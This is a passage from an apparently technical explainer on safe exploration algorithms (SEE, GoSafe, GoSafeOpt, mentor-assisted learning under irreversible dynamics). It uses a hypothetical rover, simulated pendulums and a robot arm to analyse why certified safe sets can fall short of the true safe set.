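Yang and colleagues' definition allows several equilibria, although they write of "the" equilibrium. With the looser assumption, the first two positions form one equilibrium. All 100 positions form another, because a rover that had driven the whole shelf would know the drag everywhere and could certify every position. By the same reasoning, the full true zone is an equilibrium in every problem with a well-calibrated model and a valid L. SEE starts with the smallest zone and expands it until it reaches the smallest equilibrium,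 so it misses part of the true zone whenever an equilibrium smaller than that zone exists.

### Why exact pruning is hard

The second pruning rule takes a lot of computation to check. It can be described with a graph that has one point for every combination (x, u, x′) the model allows. Two points are connected if they belong to different state-action pairs and their next states are no further apart than L times the distance between the pairs. A complete function that respects L picks one point for each of the N pairs, and the chosen points are all connected to each other, forming a clique of size N. A next state can stay only if its point belongs to such a clique.

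Finding cliques in general graphs is NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. Yang and colleagues show that exact pruning is as hard as finding cliques in graphs that come from uncertain models, but they don't prove that the problem is as hard in these graphs as in general graphs. They note that the known structure of these graphs hasn't led to a fast method.

Their practical version checks pairs of points instead. It removes a next state if some other state-action pair has no next state close enough to be consistent with it, and repeats this until nothing changes. This never removes too much, but it can remove too little. Take three state-action pairs A, B and C, each at a distance of 1 from the other two, with L = 1 and these possible next positions on a line:

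- A: −2, 0 or 2
- B: −2 or 1
- C: −1 or 2

If A leads to 0, then B must lead to 1 and C to −1, but those two positions are 2 apart, which L doesn't allow. Exact pruning therefore removes 0 from A's list. The practical version keeps 0 because it checks B and C separately, and 0 is consistent with B leading to 1 and with C leading to −1. If there is a hole at 0 and the other positions are safe, A can be used under exact pruning but not under the practical version.

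With N state-action pairs and at most M next states per pair, the practical version takes up to about N³M³ steps. If the system has two state variables and one action variable, halving the grid spacing multiplies N by 8 and M by 4, so the maximum number of steps rises by a factor of about 33,000. Yang and colleagues suggest neural networks for larger systems but don't test them.

### Three simulated systems

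The simplest test was a double integrator, a point that moves along a line and whose speed the controller can change by up to 2 at each step. Position, speed and action were whole numbers, and the point had to stay within fixed limits on position and speed. For most state-action pairs, the initial model allowed every next state within 2 grid steps of the true one, up to 13 states. Near the origin the model was exact, which gave SEE its seed.

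SEE found the whole true zone in 8 rounds, although the model still allowed an average of 5.6 false next states per pair outside it. The learner therefore didn't need an accurate model everywhere to find everything safe. On a pendulum, SEE stopped after 14 rounds, having found about half the true zone. The last system was a unicycle, a wheeled robot that travels at constant speed and has to steer around a rectangular obstacle. Its model had no exact region. The first zone was at the edge of the map furthest from the obstacle and spread from there toward the obstacle.

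| System | Change from the default settings | Rounds | Share of true zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | none (L = 1.73) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | exact region covers states within 1 of the origin, not 2 | 2 | 0.44% |
| Double integrator | initial error radius 10, not 2 | 11 | 100% |
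| Pendulum | none (L = 3) | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | L = 4 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Pendulum | exact region covers states within 4 of the origin, not 3 | 7 | 62.71% |
| Pendulum | initial error radius 4, not 3 | 6 | 10.10% |
| Unicycle | none | 10 | 95.78% |

The sudden drop between L = 1.90 and L = 2.00 resembles the drop on the shelf, where failing to certify one position rules out all the positions beyond it. The grid probably contributes, because for a pair at distance 1 from an observed pair, an L of 1.73 or 1.90 leaves nine possible next states, while an L of 2.00 leaves 13, as many as the initial model. Shrinking the exact region from 13 states to 5, with the same three actions, had a similar effect, because 5 states were too few to get exploration going.

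The pendulum's shortfall may be because the smallest equilibrium is that small, or because the approximate pruning stopped SEE before it reached that equilibrium. Yang and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't determine which is responsible.

All three simulations are small, discrete and free of noise, and SEE can start the system in any state. A rover has to drive to each state it tests, so it would also need the reach and return conditions. The shares in the table can be computed only because the researchers know the true dynamics.

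### Safe regions that the seed doesn't touch

The safe set may consist of separate pieces. Yang and colleagues note that exploration will probably fill only the piece that contains the seed, and that reaching the others would require a new start inside each one.

SafeOpt chooses among settings rather than states. On a continuous range of settings with a valid Lipschitz constant L, it stays in the connected pieces of the safe set where it started, however many times it repeats the Lipschitz step. If a setting z certifies another setting at distance d, the same lower bound certifies every setting closer to z. Because L is valid, all of these settings are safe, so no unsafe gap can separate z from the new setting.

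Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get around this by using a fact that SafeOpt ignores. When a robot tries a bad controller setting, it doesn't fail immediately. It drifts towards failure, and someone who is watching can step in. GoSafe works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt on the settings, always from the same starting state.
2. It explores settings and starting states together, to learn from which states a known setting can still keep the robot safe.
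3. It tries settings that it can't certify. If the robot reaches the border of the states covered in stage 2, GoSafe switches to a backup setting.

If a run ends without switching to a backup, the new setting is safe and seeds another round of the first two stages. An interrupted run doesn't prove that the setting is unsafe, so GoSafe may retry it once the backups cover more states.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances a pole on a rotating arm, by tuning two of the controller's gains. GoSafe found a second safe region containing a slightly better controller than the best in the first, and the pole never fell. A standard optimiser that tolerates failures found a similar controller much faster, in 28 and 18 trials, but failed 10 and 7 times.

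Stage 2 becomes impractical when the state has more than about three variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with an easier way to find backups. If a run with setting a is safe from start to finish, then a is also safe from every state the robot passed through, no matter how the robot reaches that state. Each safe run therefore yields a list of backups (a_s, x_s), each pairing a setting with a state from which it is safe.

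During a risky run, the robot measures its state x at short intervals. It can carry on only if some backup satisfies

l_n(a_s) ≥ L_x · (‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ),

where l_n(a_s) is the lower bound on the safety of setting a_s, L_x limits how fast safety changes with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. With a lower bound of 0.5, an L_x of 2 per metre and a Ξ of 5 centimetres, the robot may be up to 20 centimetres from the recorded state. When no backup passes the test, the robot switches to the one with the largest remaining margin. The switch isn't too late, because some backup passed at the previous measurement and Ξ covers the movement since then.

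The guarantee requires the usual safe seed, norm bound and Lipschitz constants, plus a known value for Ξ. It also requires a constraint that applies to each state separately, such as a minimum distance to a wall. A limit on total battery use wouldn't qualify, because the parts of the run before and after the switch could each stay within the limit but together exceed it.

Sukhija and colleagues tuned controllers for a robot arm with seven joints. In one simulated task, the safe settings formed separate regions. Over 20 runs of 200 trials, SafeOpt barely improved on its initial setting, while GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value from a grid search. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures happened during ordinary local exploration, not while it was trying uncertified settings. GoSafeOpt had no failures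 in a harder simulated task or in three runs on the real arm beside a wall, and in both it found better controllers than a version of SafeOpt. The team chose the confidence multipliers by hand, so these results don't test the theorem directly.

Neither algorithm finds every safe region. To enter a new region, GoSafeOpt needs at least one setting there whose whole run stays close to states that already have backups. Sukhija and colleagues argue that this is common, because good controllers tend to pass through similar states. But GoSafeOpt must first explore enough locally to collect the backups. In a small example, alternating one local trial with up to ten global ones left it stuck at a poor setting.

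The method finds new regions of settings, while the robot's states stay near ones it has already visited. A rover could use it to discover an unexpected way of driving over known ground, but couldn't use it to reach a plateau on the far side of a crater, because no backup would work partway down the crater wall.

### When the system can't turn back

The one-way pendulum from Prajapat and colleagues may be unable to explore even when its whole circle is safe. If its starting position is the only known safe state, it has to go all the way round to return there.

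The pendulum turns only one way, so if part of the circle is unsafe, it can't leave the start and return safely. The start is then the only state it can both reach and return from, and it misses no safe states by staying there. If the whole circle is safe, every angle belongs to the true safe set. But the algorithm can't certify the angles a few at a time, as it could for a system that turns both ways. It would have to certify the entire circle before the pendulum moved, and readings at the start give little information about the far side. The inner set therefore stays at a single point while the outer set may cover the whole circle, and no safe measurement can make the two sets match.

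One could drop the return condition if the pendulum were able to stop and hold any angle. It could then move forward slowly and take readings on the way. But if it found an unsafe region, it would have to stay in front of that region forever.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a starker case, in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. The paper's remedy is to let the agent ask a mentor, who shows which action he or she would take. The agent asks only in situations unlike those it has met before, and applies what it learns to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the share of steps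 on which it asks both approach zero.

Progress can be slow. With n state dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With five dimensions, running ten times as long therefore lowers the bound on the average shortfall per step by less than a fifth. The guarantee also covers only expected reward, so the agent may still violate a constraint at some steps.

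### Safe, learnable and found

The true safe set contains a safely learnable part, which a perfect algorithm could certify from the given seed, sensors and assumptions. A real algorithm finds some or all of that part. On the shelf with the looser assumption, all 100 positions are safe, two are learnable, and SEE finds both. If approximate pruning caused the pendulum's result, more than 52.05% of its zone was learnable.

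Proving that nothing more can be learned is usually hard. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) do it for a simple class of problems in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*. The next state is an unknown matrix times the present state, there is no noise, and the learner chooses only where to start each run. Linear inequalities describe both the initial knowledge and the safe region. For one-step runs, their algorithm either identifies a system with n state variables in at most n safe runs or proves that no sequence of safe runs could identify it.

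Linearity makes the certificate possible. Once the learner has seen where some states lead, it can predict where any weighted sum of them leads. If every start that is safe under all the remaining matrices is such a sum, no safe one-step run can reveal anything new. Longer safe runs can't either, since a start that is safe for many steps must be safe for one. Ahmadi and colleagues can therefore tell whether safe learning can't solve the problem or the algorithm has failed, which Yang and colleagues could not do for their pendulum.

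### Reading the remaining gap

The size of the gap doesn't reveal how much the learner has missed, because some of the undecided states may be unsafe. In the row of nine cells, for example, only three of the five undecided cells were safe. The edge of the certified set is more informative:

| Observation | Likely limit | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is empty | The true safe set | Nothing, if the model is well-calibrated |
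| Informative measurements remain inside S^p, or more computation on the old data enlarges it | The algorithm | More time, a finer grid, more exact pruning |
| S^p ends where l_n = 0 and the interval is narrower than ε | The tolerance | A smaller ε, a more accurate sensor |
| S^p grows sharply when recomputed with a slightly smaller L | The Lipschitz constant | Evidence for a tighter L |
| S^p ends where l_n is still positive | The dynamics or the time limit | Longer trips, a sensor that reads ahead, a backup policy |
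| Ground with u_n < 0 separates S^p from the rest of S^o | The seed | A second seed |

Checking the algorithm first makes sense because it requires only computation. Some algorithms already do part of this check. When CoLSafe-MDP, from Murali and colleagues, finds no certified state that might still enlarge S^p, it measures elsewhere in S^p to learn the rewards and constraint there more accurately. With a finer grid or a tighter L, it might still find a way to expand.

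Recomputing S^p with a smaller L is also harmless as long as the rover doesn't act on the result. If the set hardly changes, a better estimate of L isn't worth much effort. If the set grows from 1% of the map to all of it, as the double integrator's zone did, the estimate is worth improving with physical knowledge or data from similar ground. A large increase doesn't justify adopting the smaller L, which may be invalid.

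The case in the last row of the table is rare in practice, because readings taken from safe ground seldom rule out distant ground. A rover on one side of a ravine may therefore find a single wide gap between the inner and outer approximations, starting at the edge of the inner one, and keep looking for a route that doesn't exist. An image from orbit could show both the ravine and flat ground beyond it where a second rover could land.
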